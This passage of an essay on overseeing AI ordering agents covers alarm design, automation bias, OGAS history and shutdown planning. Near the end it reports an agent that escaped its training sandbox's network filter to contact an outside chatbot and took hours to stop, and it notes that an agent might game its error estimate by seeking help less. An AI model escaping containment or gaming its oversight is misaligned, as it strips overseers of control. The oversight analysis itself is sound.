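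*Cybernetic Revolutionaries* concludes that the safeguards would have been easy to get around. But in practice, Cybersyn had little power over anyone. Espejo and Benadof could not force factories to take part, and the team had to keep reminding managers to send their daily figures. When one supportive manager left Mademsa, an electrical equipment maker, the factory stopped working on the system. The critics were right about what the design would allow, but there is little evidence that the system controlled Chileans in 1973.

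While Mademsa took part, its workers used the production indices to argue for bonuses. If they had succeeded, the factory would have had a reason to inflate the figures. Shalizi notes that Medina never mentions anyone on the project worrying about false data. A company that uses alarms to judge its store managers gives them a similar reason to hide problems.

### A thousand alarms a day

Cybersyn monitored factories that people ran, and its planners could give a manager days to respond. An AI agent can send a wrong order in seconds, so a company needs to hold a suspicious order until someone checks it. The volume of readings is also much larger now. A hundred plants with five indicators each would have sent Cybersyn 500 readings a day. If 1 percent of normal readings had set off an alarm, one person could have checked the five false alarms in a morning.

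Suppose a retailer's software checks 100,000 readings a day, of which 100 show real faults. It detects 95 percent of the faults and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of the other readings. Staff then face 1,094 alarms, of which 95 are real and 999 are false. Under 9 percent of the alarms are real, even though the software seems very accurate. At five minutes each, checking them takes about 91 hours, more than eleven people can do in an eight-hour day.

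The retailer can reduce the number of alarms by requiring a larger departure from the forecast to trigger one, but then it misses more faults. The next table assumes that normal readings follow a bell curve and that every fault shifts a reading by the same amount.

| False-alarm rate | Faults detected | Faults missed | Total alarms | Share that are real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 99 | 1 | 5,094 | 2 percent | 425 hours |
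| 1 percent | 95 | 5 | 1,094 | 9 percent | 91 hours |
| 0.1 percent | 81 | 19 | 181 | 45 percent | 15 hours |
| 0.01 percent | 60 | 40 | 70 | 86 percent | 6 hours |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent saves 76 hours of work a day but misses 14 more faults, which is about five and a half hours saved per additional missed fault. If an hour of staff time costs $40, the change is worthwhile only if a missed fault costs less than about $220 on average.

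Waiting for a second reading can work better than changing the threshold. If the software raises an alarm only after two unusual readings in a row, and chance errors in the two are independent, it detects about 90 of the 100 faults and raises 10 false alarms. Reviewing these roughly 100 alarms takes a little over eight hours. But a stuck scanner will repeat the same wrong figure, so the second reading should come from a different source where possible. Waiting also doesn't help with an order that the supplier will ship within the hour.

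Beer's idea of warning the factory first looks more attractive given these numbers. If the retailer has 200 stores and sends each alarm to the store concerned, each store gets five or six a day. Its staff can deal with them in under half an hour, and they can check the shelf in person. If they settle 80 percent, about 220 alarms a day reach head office. The company should still check some of the alarms that stores dismiss, since a store that caused a problem may prefer to close the case.

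### How well people catch the errors

A person who sees an alarm can still make the wrong decision. Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a computer's advice when one should not. Most of the careful experiments come from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. Those doctors scored 73 percent for diagnostic accuracy and the others 85 percent, although all 44 had training in AI.

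Experience only partly protects people from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Moderately experienced | 81 percent | 25 percent |
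| Very experienced | 82 percent | 46 percent |

*Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which 28 specialists estimated the share of tumor cells in images. In 7 percent of cases, wrong advice from the AI led them to abandon a correct first estimate. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it appeared to make the consequences worse. The rate may have been so low because the specialists made their own estimates before seeing the advice, though the task was also different. A retailer could likewise ask a buyer to write down a quantity before seeing the agent's proposal.

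*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. However, *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) found that people relied less on wrong answers when an explanation made checking much easier than doing the task themselves. A buyer can check last week's sales, the current stock and incoming deliveries in a minute, so these figures are more useful than a paragraph on why the agent expects high demand for heaters.

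Heavy workloads create the opposite problem, in which people start ignoring good warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) examines the reminders that software showed to doctors and other clinicians. They were about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received during a patient's visit. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways.

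Rare faults are hard to notice, even for people who are looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched cluttered images for a target. They missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. In the retailer's first example, a reviewer who dismisses every alarm without reading it will be right 91 percent of the time.

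These percentages will not carry over exactly to purchase orders, because the studies used medical images and researchers planted many of the errors. But overseers should not assume that a reviewer catches everything. If the software detects 95 of 100 faults and reviewers recognize only half of those, the company stops 47 or 48 of the 100.

### Choosing thresholds and testing reviewers

A decision is worth sending to a person if

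chance that it is wrong × chance that the reviewer corrects it × loss avoided > cost of the review

Suppose an order has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, a reviewer would correct half of such errors, and each correction saves $1,000 on average. Reviewing the order is then worth $10. A five-minute review at $40 an hour costs about $3.33, so a person should see the order. If a correction would save only $100, the review is worth $1, and the company should let the order through without one. A company that uses the same threshold for every product will therefore waste time reviewing cheap mistakes and miss some expensive ones.

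A separate program, tested against past results, should estimate how likely the agent's decision is to be wrong. An agent that makes this estimate itself can be confidently wrong, and its score may improve if it asks for help less often.

The staff also have to be able to review the total number of alarms. Two reviewers who each spend six hours a day on alarms can handle 144 a day. With the software in the table, that limit means missing about 22 faults a day. If that is too many, the retailer needs more reviewers, better software or an agent that makes fewer decisions, because telling the same two people to review faster would only hide the shortage.

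Reviewers should see some decisions that raised no alarm, for the same reason that random audits include sites nobody suspects. In the first example, only five faults remain among almost 99,000 readings without an alarm, so a small random sample will almost never contain one. The sample can still reveal that the alarm has stopped working. If 1 percent of the unflagged decisions were wrong, checking 300 a week would very probably turn up an error, by the same arithmetic as for audits, and would take 25 hours. Reviewers can look for ordinary misses in a second sample, drawn from expensive orders that almost set off an alarm.

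The company should also record how often reviewers overrule the system. This matters most for products like Amazon's planning agents for outside customers, which act only after somebody approves. If reviewers approve 10,000 consecutive proposals, the agent may be excellent, or the reviewers may not be reading them. To find out which, the overseer can mix 50 proposals with known errors into a month's work and make sure none are carried out, even if approved. If reviewers catch 30, their catch rate is about 60 percent, give or take 14 points. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not when.

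A high rate of overruling does not prove good judgment either. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports a trial at a car parts retailer. Merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall, but raised it for products whose sales were still growing, where past data were probably a poor guide. A retailer can run a similar test on low-value orders by applying a random half of its reviewers' corrections and keeping the agent's original order for the rest. Comparing results by product type shows where a person's review makes a difference.

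## Dealing with institutions that block or capture the system

Good alarms are of little use if departments withhold their figures. Cybersyn's directors could not force Chilean factories to take part, and Soviet reformers faced far more powerful organizations. Between 1959 and 1970, Anatoly Kitov and then Viktor Glushkov asked the Soviet leadership for a national computer network. The state bought many computers but never connected them into the system either man had proposed.

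### Kitov's two proposals

Kitov's project came before Glushkov's, though popular accounts often merge the two. In January 1959 Kitov, who held a senior post at a Defense Ministry computing center, wrote to Nikita Khrushchev and proposed replacing "manual and personal forms of management" (the online Computer Museum's translation) with automated systems. The leadership accepted part of the proposal and agreed to speed up computer production, according to *Pioneers of Soviet Computing* (Malinovsky, 2010), a history by one of Glushkov's colleagues.

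That fall, Kitov went further and proposed that the Defense Ministry's computing centers form a network serving both the armed forces and the civilian economy. His report also sharply criticized the ministry for neglecting computers, and a commission of the same ministry reviewed it. The party expelled Kitov, and he lost his post, in June 1960 according to a colleague's memoir, *Remembering Anatoliy Ivanovich Kitov* (Computer Museum). Mamali (2017), reviewing Benjamin Peters's history *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), adds that Kitov faced a show trial and that the second proposal never reached any Soviet leader, which would mean it stopped with the people it criticized.

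### Glushkov's network

In November 1962 Aleksei Kosygin, then first deputy premier, told Glushkov to start work on a computerized system for managing the economy. The main source for what happened next is Glushkov's own account, which he dictated in the hospital in January 1982, weeks before his death, and which Malinovsky published. It is detailed but one-sided, and Glushkov even suspected that CIA disinformation had turned the party's Central Committee against his work.

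The network, later part of OGAS, was to have three tiers. About 20,000 local centers would serve enterprises and ministries. Above them, 100 to 200 centers in large cities would exchange data over high-capacity lines, with one national center at the top. Authorized users would be able to retrieve information from anywhere in the network. Glushkov also designed mathematical models for managing the economy and a system of electronic money. The president of the Academy of Sciences advised him to leave out the electronic money because it was too controversial. Mamali reports that Glushkov wanted the state to keep dossiers on every worker.

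Glushkov estimated that the system would cost 20 billion rubles over fifteen years and return at least 100 billion. He told Kosygin that it would be more complicated than the space and nuclear programs combined.

A commission removed the economic models from the project before it reached the government in June 1964. Officials burned that part because it was top secret, so nobody can check whether the models would have worked. The rest of the project still threatened the Central Statistical Administration, because other agencies could have obtained figures without asking it. Its head, Vadim Starovsky, objected that Lenin had initiated the agency and that it was doing its job well.

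In November the government assigned Starovsky's agency to revise the project. Over two years, its staff studied the flow of documents in two remote places, the Arkhangelsk region and the city of Nukus. They concluded that computers there would need to perform only 2,000 operations a second. They had calculated the speed needed to process the existing paperwork, but Glushkov wanted to change how the economy kept its accounts.

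Another commission rejected this version, and the work passed to Gosplan. By 1968 Gosplan had drafted a decree instead of a design, under which each ministry would build its own system and the systems would somehow merge later. The Defense Ministry, the statistical agency and Gosplan had each judged or rewritten a proposal that would have reduced their own power.

### October 1, 1970

The project revived when Soviet leaders learned of ARPANET, the American research network launched in 1969. Glushkov begged a party secretary, Andrei Kirilenko, not to appoint another commission, because he believed commissions ruined every project. The leadership appointed one anyway. This time Glushkov wanted a new state committee to direct the work, supported by ten to fifteen research institutes. By his account, every member of the commission agreed except the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov.

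The Politburo considered the plan on October 1, 1970. The New East Digital Archive says that Leonid Brezhnev and Kosygin had promised their backing, but both were away. Garbuzov told the meeting about a poultry farm near Minsk where a computer switched the lights on and off, and played music when a hen laid an egg. He argued that the country should automate all its poultry farms before thinking about a national system.

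Mikhail Suslov, who chaired the meeting, admitted that the Politburo might be making a mistake. It nevertheless adopted a smaller plan, which put a network of computing centers, without the economic models, under a department of an existing committee. Peters concludes, in a passage quoted by Danny Reviews, that the Politburo left OGAS "neither fully rejected nor approved".

Two years later, Glushkov heard that Garbuzov had privately warned Kosygin that the Central Committee would use the new committee to monitor Kosygin's economic decisions. Peters reports a rumor that the Finance Ministry threatened to undermine the project if its rival, the statistical agency, kept control of it. Both stories are secondhand. If Glushkov's is true, Kosygin's presence might not have saved the plan.

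### A system for every ministry

During the 1970s the Soviet government spent heavily on computerized management but did not change the balance of power. Gerovitch (2015), in *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, compares the ministries to fiefdoms that did not want to share information or decisions. Each ministry built a system that could not exchange data with the others.

Glushkov had tried to prevent this in the defense industries. He obtained a decree that 600 systems in nine ministries should follow one standard design, but only one ministry adopted it widely. Ministries that already had their own systems refused to change them. Without a common format, the work of connecting systems grows quickly as their number rises. Nine systems need 36 two-way translation programs, one for each pair, but only nine if each system translates to and from a common format. An undated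 CIA report describes Soviet engineers still trying to integrate the separate systems inside enterprises.

Paperwork grew along with the computers. According to Gerovitch, about 4 billion documents a year circulated in the Soviet economy in the early 1970s, and about 800 billion, or 3,000 for every citizen, by the mid-1980s. This is a 200-fold increase, so the two counts may not cover the same kinds of document. One factory manager needed more than 60 signatures to get approval to make an ordinary flat iron.

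### What each group stood to lose

| Group | What it controlled | What a shared network threatened |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Ministry | Its own computers | Exclusive use of them, and secrecy |
| Central Statistical Administration | National statistics | Its position as the source of official figures |
| Gosplan | Drafting the plan | Its methods, which outside models might have replaced |
| Finance Ministry | Budgets | Its influence over money going to a new body |
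| Industrial ministries | Data and materials within their industries | Their freedom to move resources without Gosplan's knowledge |
| Factory managers | Reports on output and capacity | Their ability to hide reserves |

The reformers had interests too. *Academy of Sciences and New Approaches to Economic Planning in the USSR* (Safronov, 2024) describes the new planning methods of the late 1950s partly as the product of a struggle between Gosplan and academic economists. The economists got their phrases into party documents and leaders' speeches, built coalitions, and portrayed Gosplan's staff as incapable of applying the new ideas. Kantorovich's mathematics had gone unused in planning for about twenty years because he had no such coalition. Glushkov's state committee would have given scientists a direct route to the Politburo, so officials had some reason to see OGAS as a bid for power.

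### Why the network failed

Peters blames competition between institutions that no one effectively regulated. In a phrase that Mamali quotes, the command economy was "hierarchical on paper and heterarchical in practice". A heterarchy has several competing standards for judging what is good, and no single authority to settle conflicts between them. Maceviciute (2017), who worked on information systems in Soviet Lithuania, writes in another review of the book that everyone experienced the gap between the ideal command economy and the haphazard reality.

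Gerovitch's *InterNyet* (2008) traces how party and government agencies debated and revised the proposals, and emphasizes how users changed the technology. This account explains why the ministries bought plenty of computers provided that they could keep them under their own control, which simple hostility to computers would not explain.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If unregulated competition was the problem, a neutral body with the power to enforce a common data format might have solved much of it. If agencies adapted every system to protect themselves, they would have sent distorted figures in that format too. The failure of the standard design in the defense ministries fits Peters's view, while Gerovitch's fits the ministries' refusal to give Gosplan true figures for the long-term plan even after they had connected to it.

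ARPANET is a weak comparison for either argument. It linked research computers, whose owners had much less to lose by sharing than a ministry with hidden stocks of steel. Gilbey (2016), also reviewing Peters, points out that commercial networks in the West remained a mix of incompatible products until the 1980s. The Soviet Union was therefore not alone in having incompatible systems, though in the West no national plan depended on joining them.

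Liberal economists opposed OGAS for a different reason. Reformers such as Evsei Liberman wanted enterprises to make more decisions for themselves, and OGAS would have strengthened central control. This objection is strong, because OGAS would have made any record accessible from anywhere and kept a dossier on every worker. But the economists also told Kosygin that their own reform would cost no more than the paper for the decree. The 1965 reform cost more than that, because it rewarded factories for putting extra steel into machines.

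### When resistance is a sound check

An official can have selfish reasons for a correct objection. Suppose OGAS would have returned 100 billion rubles if it worked and nothing if it failed. At a cost of 20 billion, it would have been worth building only if its chance of success exceeded 20 percent. If Glushkov had overestimated the return twofold, that chance would have had to exceed 40 percent. Nobody had run a national economy this way, so a finance minister could reasonably have refused to commit the full amount.

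A careful minister could also have offered to pay for only the first stage, which Glushkov priced at 5 billion rubles. If that stage had shown reliably whether the system worked, failure would have cost 5 billion, while success would have gained 80 billion. The project would then have been worth starting even with only about a 6 percent chance of success. This assumes the agencies would have let the trial run fairly, which was far from certain.

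A sound objection identifies a problem that somebody can fix or test. Kitov was punished, but the armed forces' objection to sharing computers met this standard. In a war, the military would have taken over the network, leaving the economy without its computers just when planners needed them most. Kitov could have answered with a plan for backup machines. Starovsky's appeal to Lenin did not identify a problem that Glushkov could address. Garbuzov was right that small, useful applications should come before a national system, but automating poultry farms would not have shown whether a network could help steel mills and railways.

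The critics of OGAS may have saved the state 20 billion rubles, but the ministries went on to build separate systems that Gerovitch calls expensive and largely useless. An overseer who rejects a common system should estimate the cost of the separate ones that departments will build instead.

Glushkov's team did better where the person in charge wanted its help. In 1965 the director of a television factory in Lviv heard him lecture and invited him to build a management system there. A team of fifteen spent two years on it, and it went into operation. A company can also begin with a willing department, but its second trial should include an unwilling one, because volunteers make almost any system look easier to introduce than it is.

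### Withheld data and workarounds today

The disconnected software that Gieger and Metzger describe in today's supply chains may result from old equipment or from rivalry between departments. An overseer can distinguish the two causes by offering to pay for connecting a department's software and to do the technical work. If the department still delays, it probably has a reason other than old equipment.

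Suppliers often have good reasons to withhold data such as the cost records that Long and colleagues pooled to train their agents. Suppose a supplier makes heaters for $70 each and sells them to a retailer for $100. If the retailer's software has access to the supplier's costs, the retailer will push for a price much closer to $70. The supplier can safely share delivery dates and available capacity, and the retailer should not ask for more than its orders require. If better planning does need cost data, an independent firm could hold them and return only the resulting plan.

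Staff can also accept a system officially and ignore it in practice, as Kushnirsky's planners in Ukraine eventually did. Workarounds contain useful information, and a company that banned them all would lose gains like those the car parts merchants made on products with growing sales. The company should ask staff to record each workaround and the reason for it, promise not to punish them for doing so, and compare the results with what the system proposed. If buyers keep a private spreadsheet because the software doesn't account for a supplier's holidays, the company should correct the software.

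### When nobody can refuse

Soviet ministries could resist because nobody could plan without their data and staff. A company that hands its purchasing to an outside operator may lose that protection. Its buyers leave, its records move into the operator's software, and its contracts come to depend on it. People may then stop objecting because they no longer have an alternative.

Suppose a retailer pays an operator $1 million a year, and a competitor offers the same service at the same price. Switching would cost the retailer $3 million for moving the data, retraining staff and correcting early mistakes. Over a three-year contract, the operator can therefore charge almost $1 million a year extra before the retailer would save money by leaving. If the retailer spends $200,000 a year to keep its own usable copy of the data and a few trained buyers, and this cuts the cost of switching to $600,000,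 the operator can charge at most about $200,000 a year extra. Spending that $200,000 a year reduces the most the retailer could lose to overcharging by $800,000 a year.

A company can lose the skill of planning orders without anyone deciding to. If a fifth of its buyers leave each year and it replaces none, only about a third remain after five years. The company should decide how many people it needs who can still plan an order, and hire when the number falls below that. The contract for the system should let the company export past orders, corrections and settings in a form that another program can read. A file of final orders is not enough, because it leaves out what buyers taught the system by correcting it.

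### The gradual disempowerment argument

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends this concern from companies to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so they cannot neglect them completely. In the United States, pay for labor accounts for around 60 percent of national output, and consumer spending for around 70 percent.

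If AI does most of the work more cheaply, the second form of protection weakens. This weakens the first too, since a strike puts little pressure on a company that needs no workers, and consumers without wages have little to spend. Competition speeds up the change because companies that keep close human oversight of supply chains, for example, may lose business to those that don't. People also stop learning skills that they expect machines to take over.

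Governments might not correct the problem. A state funded by taxes on AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some states funded by oil revenue. It could pay everyone an income, but people would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could permanently lose its influence even if every AI system followed its instructions and none tried to seize power. They also write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this.

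Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that their scenario contains feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it. People interpret what is happening to them and organize against it. Their expectations alone can change events, just as depositors who wrongly believe a bank is failing can bring it down. Jedlička therefore expects major conflict before or during the spread of AI, and thinks the conflict could redirect or reverse the process.

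This makes a smooth, unopposed decline less likely. But Jedlička slightly overstates the omission, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes and protests and explain why AI could make them less effective. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) formalizes this concern, with bargaining protecting people only while what an AI gains from working with them, plus what it would lose in a conflict, exceeds the share of resources they need. For example, suppose people need 30 units. If an AI gains 20 from working with them and would lose 15 in a conflict, the total of 35 protects them. If it finds substitutes for most of their work and gains only 5, the total falls to 20 and no longer protects them.

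The history of OGAS supports Jedlička's claim that institutions resist a system before it is in place. Those institutions still had their data, budgets and staff, so the case is weak evidence of what people could do after losing them. It also shows that resistance may protect a ministry's privileges instead of the public. The gradual disempowerment argument is still a forecast based on plausible mechanisms, without measurements of how far they have gone, but it gives overseers a practical reason to keep skills and data while doing so is easy.

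### Mapping, contesting and measuring

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people may be able to keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems. For example, a supplier needs fair orders and a way to get mistakes corrected, but it does not need to run the retailer's software. The overseer's first task is to find out what each party needs to protect. The next table lists these needs for a case where software moves spare stock between a retailer's 50 stores.

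| Party | What it could lose | How it might respond | What the overseer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store managers | Spare stock that protects their bonuses | Report less stock than they have | Stop counting shortages caused by transfers against them |
| Buyers | Discretion, and possibly their jobs | Return to private spreadsheets | Protect their jobs during the trial and record their corrections |
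| Suppliers | Bargaining power | Withhold figures | Ask only for dates and capacity |
| Software operator | The contract | Make leaving difficult | Require exports and test them |

Somebody should also calculate the losses. If the transfers save $500,000 a year but cost each of 50 managers an average of $2,000 in bonuses, the company can repay the full $100,000 and still save $400,000. Without that payment, it is asking the managers to report honestly at their own expense. Compensation should cover only legitimate losses, since a manager who profited from padding has no claim to the lost income.

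Affected parties also need a right to contest decisions. A supplier whose orders fall because the software recorded a late delivery should learn the reason, see the record and be able to challenge it before the cut takes effect. The person who decides the challenge should not work for the software's operator or for the department that benefits from the cut, and must have the power to restore the orders. If the record was wrong, the company should look for other suppliers affected by the same mistake. At Amazon, explaining a change in a seller's stock levels can take hundreds of hours, and that much work would make the right to contest almost useless. A company can reduce the work by saving the data and rules behind each decision when it is made.

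A company cannot tell from complaints alone how often the system is wrong. Suppose suppliers contest 200 of 10,000 decisions and win 60 cases. The company then checks 300 of the uncontested decisions at random and finds 6 errors, or 2 percent. That suggests roughly 200 more errors among the 9,800 uncontested decisions, so the complaints process caught only about a quarter of the total. The estimate is rough because the sample is small, but it is enough to show that a lack of complaints does not mean suppliers are satisfied.

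The people who run the system should not measure its results. Suppose an operator earns a share of the savings and reports that annual shipping costs fell from $10 million to $9 million. If cheaper fuel alone would have reduced them to $9.2 million, the system saved $200,000, not $1 million. A separate team should keep the original invoices, choose the comparison and publish its method before the results arrive. Neither the operator nor the purchasing department should fund this team. The Soviet statistical agency was separate from the ministries that ran the factories, but it relied on the factories' own reports, so the team must also be able to enter a warehouse and count the stock.

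## Fixing the system's authority and the way to stop it

If a measurement team finds that an allocation system is doing harm, the finding helps only if somebody has the power to limit or stop the system. A company should decide who has that power before the system places its first order. For example, a hypothetical European company distributes medicines to pharmacies and hospitals from 200 depots. Trucks refill the depots from a central warehouse, which buys from manufacturers. The company wants an AI agent to do the ordering.

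### Sorting the decisions

The company sorts the agent's decisions by how much money they involve, whether it can undo them, and whether a mistake could hurt anyone outside the company.

| Decision | Number and typical value | Can the company undo it? | Who else could a mistake hurt? | Agent's authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refill a depot with ordinary medicines | 6,000 a day, €200 each | Until the truck leaves the next morning | Few people, since pharmacies keep some stock | Acts |
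| Buy from a manufacturer | 150 a day, €8,000 each | Within 24 hours | Other distributors' customers, if supplies are tight | Acts within a cap |
| Move a scarce medicine between depots | 40 a day, €1,500 each | Only by trucking it back, which takes two days | Patients near the depot that gives it up | Proposes |
| Choose which hospitals go without in a national shortage | A few a month | No | Patients | Excluded |

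The most worrying of the three answers should decide the agent's authority. Someone could die if the agent sends €1,500 worth of antivenom to the wrong town, whereas €20,000 worth of surplus paracetamol would only need storing for a few months. The company would miss this difference if it looked only at money, because it would then worry most about the purchases.

Some actions need different rules for starting and stopping them. When a manufacturer recalls a batch, the agent may freeze it immediately, but only a pharmacist may release it, because a needless freeze usually does less harm than shipping a contaminated drug. The agent may never change its own limits.

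The agent's purchases have three caps. It may spend up to €20,000 on one order and €1.5 million in one day, a quarter more than the usual €1.2 million. Each week, it may buy no more than one and a half times a medicine's normal weekly use. Without the daily cap, it could split a €200,000 purchase into ten orders, and without the cap on each medicine, it could spend the whole day's budget on one drug. Budget caps lowered costs in Long and colleagues' simulations. But a cap can block a purchase that patients need, so any order above a cap goes to a buyer.

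The company should check that it could survive the agent spending up to its caps. Suppose the agent spends €1.5 million a day on medicines nobody needs. If staff notice after three days, they can cancel the last day's orders but must accept the other €3 million worth. If the company recovers 70 percent of that through returns and slow sales, it loses €900,000. Halving the daily cap would halve the loss but would also block ordinary purchases. Instead, a buyer should review the purchases every day, while the company can still cancel all of them.

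The written grant of authority should specify the exact version of the agent, its limits, the manager responsible for it and the people who may stop it. The grant should expire after a year. If nobody renews it, the agent goes back to only proposing orders, so a missed review can't extend its authority.

### Widening and withdrawing authority

Gieger and Metzger describe a "learning loop" in which people first validate an agent's proposals and the company records their decisions. The agent gains autonomy as its accuracy improves. The company still has to decide how accurate the agent must be at each stage, and it should do so before it sees the results.

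| Stage | Refills | Purchases | Minimum time | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposes | Proposes | 3 months | No serious error in 3,000 randomly chosen proposals |
| 2 | Acts at 20 depots | Proposes | 3 months | No more shortages than at 20 similar depots run by staff |
| 3 | Acts at 100 depots | Acts up to €5,000 | 6 months | A successful halt drill, and no rise in shortages or waste |
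| 4 | Acts at all 200 depots | Acts up to €20,000 | Yearly renewal | |

By the same arithmetic as for audits, finding no serious error in 3,000 proposals suggests that the rate is below one in a thousand. At 6,000 refills a day, that could still mean up to six serious errors daily. This would be an improvement if staff now make ten a day, but if they make two, the company needs about 9,000 proposals with no serious error to show that the agent is at least as good.

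For stage 2, the company should pick 40 suitable depots and draw lots to decide which 20 the agent will run, instead of asking for volunteers.

Withdrawing authority should take much less time than granting it. The agent drops back one stage automatically if more than 3 percent of pharmacies' orders go unfilled for three days in a row. It returns to stage 1 if it reports a false stock count or if the developer replaces the underlying model, although a shorter trial may be enough after a minor update. Any pharmacist on duty can stop the agent. Restoring its authority takes two people, one from outside the purchasing department.

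The company has to stop people from loosening these limits to avoid embarrassment. Managers who like the agent could raise the 3 percent limit to 5 percent, much as Soviet ministries cut the targets of failing factories.

### The week after a halt

The distributor's operations continue after it stops its agent. Trucks are already on the road, manufacturers are still filling last week's orders, and pharmacies still need medicines. The company therefore needs a fallback rule for ordering, enough stock to last until the rule takes effect, and staff who have practiced using the rule.

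Each depot, for example, issues 100 packs of a common antibiotic every day and normally has 250 left in the evening. Orders leave by truck the morning after they are placed and arrive a day later. One weekend, a fault makes the agent order 200 packs a day for each of 100 depots and none for the other 100. The total is still the usual 20,000 packs a day, so a cap on the total would not block the orders. A pharmacist notices at nine on Monday morning and halts the agent, but the trucks carrying both days' orders have already left.

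The fallback rule is simple enough to print on a card. Every evening, each depot orders

450 − packs on the shelf − packs already on the way

The 450 covers the normal reserve of 250 and two days of use. The table shows the stock at the end of each day, with and without this rule.

| Day | Skipped depot, no new orders | Skipped depot, fallback rule | Oversupplied depot, fallback rule | Packs reaching all depots under the rule |
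|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 150 | 150 | 350 | 20,000 |
| Tuesday | 50 | 50 | 450 | 20,000 |
| Wednesday | 0, with 50 packs short | 250 | 350 | 30,000 |
| Thursday | 0, with 100 packs short | 250 | 250 | 10,000 |
| Friday | 0, with 100 packs short | 250 | 250 | 20,000 |
| Saturday | 0, with 100 packs short | 250 | 250 | 20,000 |
| Sunday | 0, with 100 packs short | 250 | 250 | 20,000 |

Without new orders, the oversupplied depots would run out on Sunday too. The network would be 50,000 packs short over the week, more than a third of what customers need. With the fallback rule, no depot runs out, but the central warehouse needs 10,000 more packs than usual for Wednesday's deliveries, and enough trucks to carry them.

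The rule works only if staff apply it on Monday evening. If they need until Tuesday to find the instructions, the skipped depots receive nothing on Wednesday, and each falls 50 packs short because its reserve of 250 doesn't cover a third day of missing orders. The company could instead keep 400 packs at every depot, enough for four days, but that would take 30,000 extra packs of one medicine alone. Having staff practise the rule would be much cheaper.

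Staff should count the shelves by hand, because a wrong stock record may have caused the fault. They also have to add any stock that has been ordered but hasn't arrived. A clerk at a skipped depot who forgot Monday's order of 300 would order 400 packs on Tuesday instead of 100, the same mistake that causes wild swings in the Beer Game.

A depot's 30 daily refill orders take an hour and a half by hand, at three minutes each. The 150 purchases take 25 hours at ten minutes each, so the company needs at least four buyers who can still order by hand. Every three months, the purchasing office and a different 50 depots should work by hand for a day, so that each depot practices once a year.

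The company also needs separate switches for refills, purchases and transfers, since only the refills had gone wrong in this example. Each switch should cancel the agent's permission to order as well as shut down its software. Otherwise another copy of the agent could still place orders, or an order waiting in a queue could still reach the warehouse.

### What a 35-second halt can do

Stopping an AI system can take hours, as OpenAI learned in September 2026. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes an agent that found a gap in the network filtering around its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about 12 minutes after the agent first got a question through, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have shut down automatically, but it continued until employees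 stopped it manually, roughly two and a half hours after the alert.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out different safeguards for each stage of a model's use. The company contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and watches them closely during internal use, and guards against misuse once outside customers have access. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the central system for stopping models during research. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

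Suppose the distributor's agent places its 6,000 refill orders evenly over a ten-hour day, or ten a minute. If stopping it took as long as it did in September, it would place about 1,600 orders after the fault began, compared with about six in 35 seconds. But the 35 seconds start only when somebody decides to intervene. In September, nobody acknowledged the alert for 15 minutes, long enough for the agent to place 150 orders. In the antibiotic example, the fault ran for two days before the pharmacist noticed it. The distributor would gain more from detecting faults sooner than from making the switch faster.

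Control Room is also built to stop model output if Control Room itself fails. This is a sensible default for research, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time and computing. The distributor needs a different default, because an unnecessary stop starts to empty its depots. If its control system fails, a separate computer should take over with the fallback rule, and staff should order by hand if that computer fails too.

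### One system or several

A single system for all 200 depots can share their reserves. Suppose daily demand for the antibiotic varies at each depot with a standard deviation of 30 packs, and a busy day at one depot says nothing about the others. To have a 98 percent chance of meeting a day's demand, a group of *n* depots needs a shared reserve of

2.05 × 30 × √*n*

packs beyond its average daily use.

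| Arrangement | Total reserve | Depots that one system's fault can reach |
|---|---|---|
| 200 separate systems | about 12,300 packs | 1 |
| Four regional systems | about 1,740 packs | 50 |
| One central system | about 870 packs | 200 |

Going from 200 systems to four saves more than 10,000 packs. Merging the four into one saves only another 870 and exposes every depot to the same fault. A flu outbreak can raise demand everywhere at once and trucks take time to move stock, so the real savings from sharing would be smaller, which further weakens the case for one central system.

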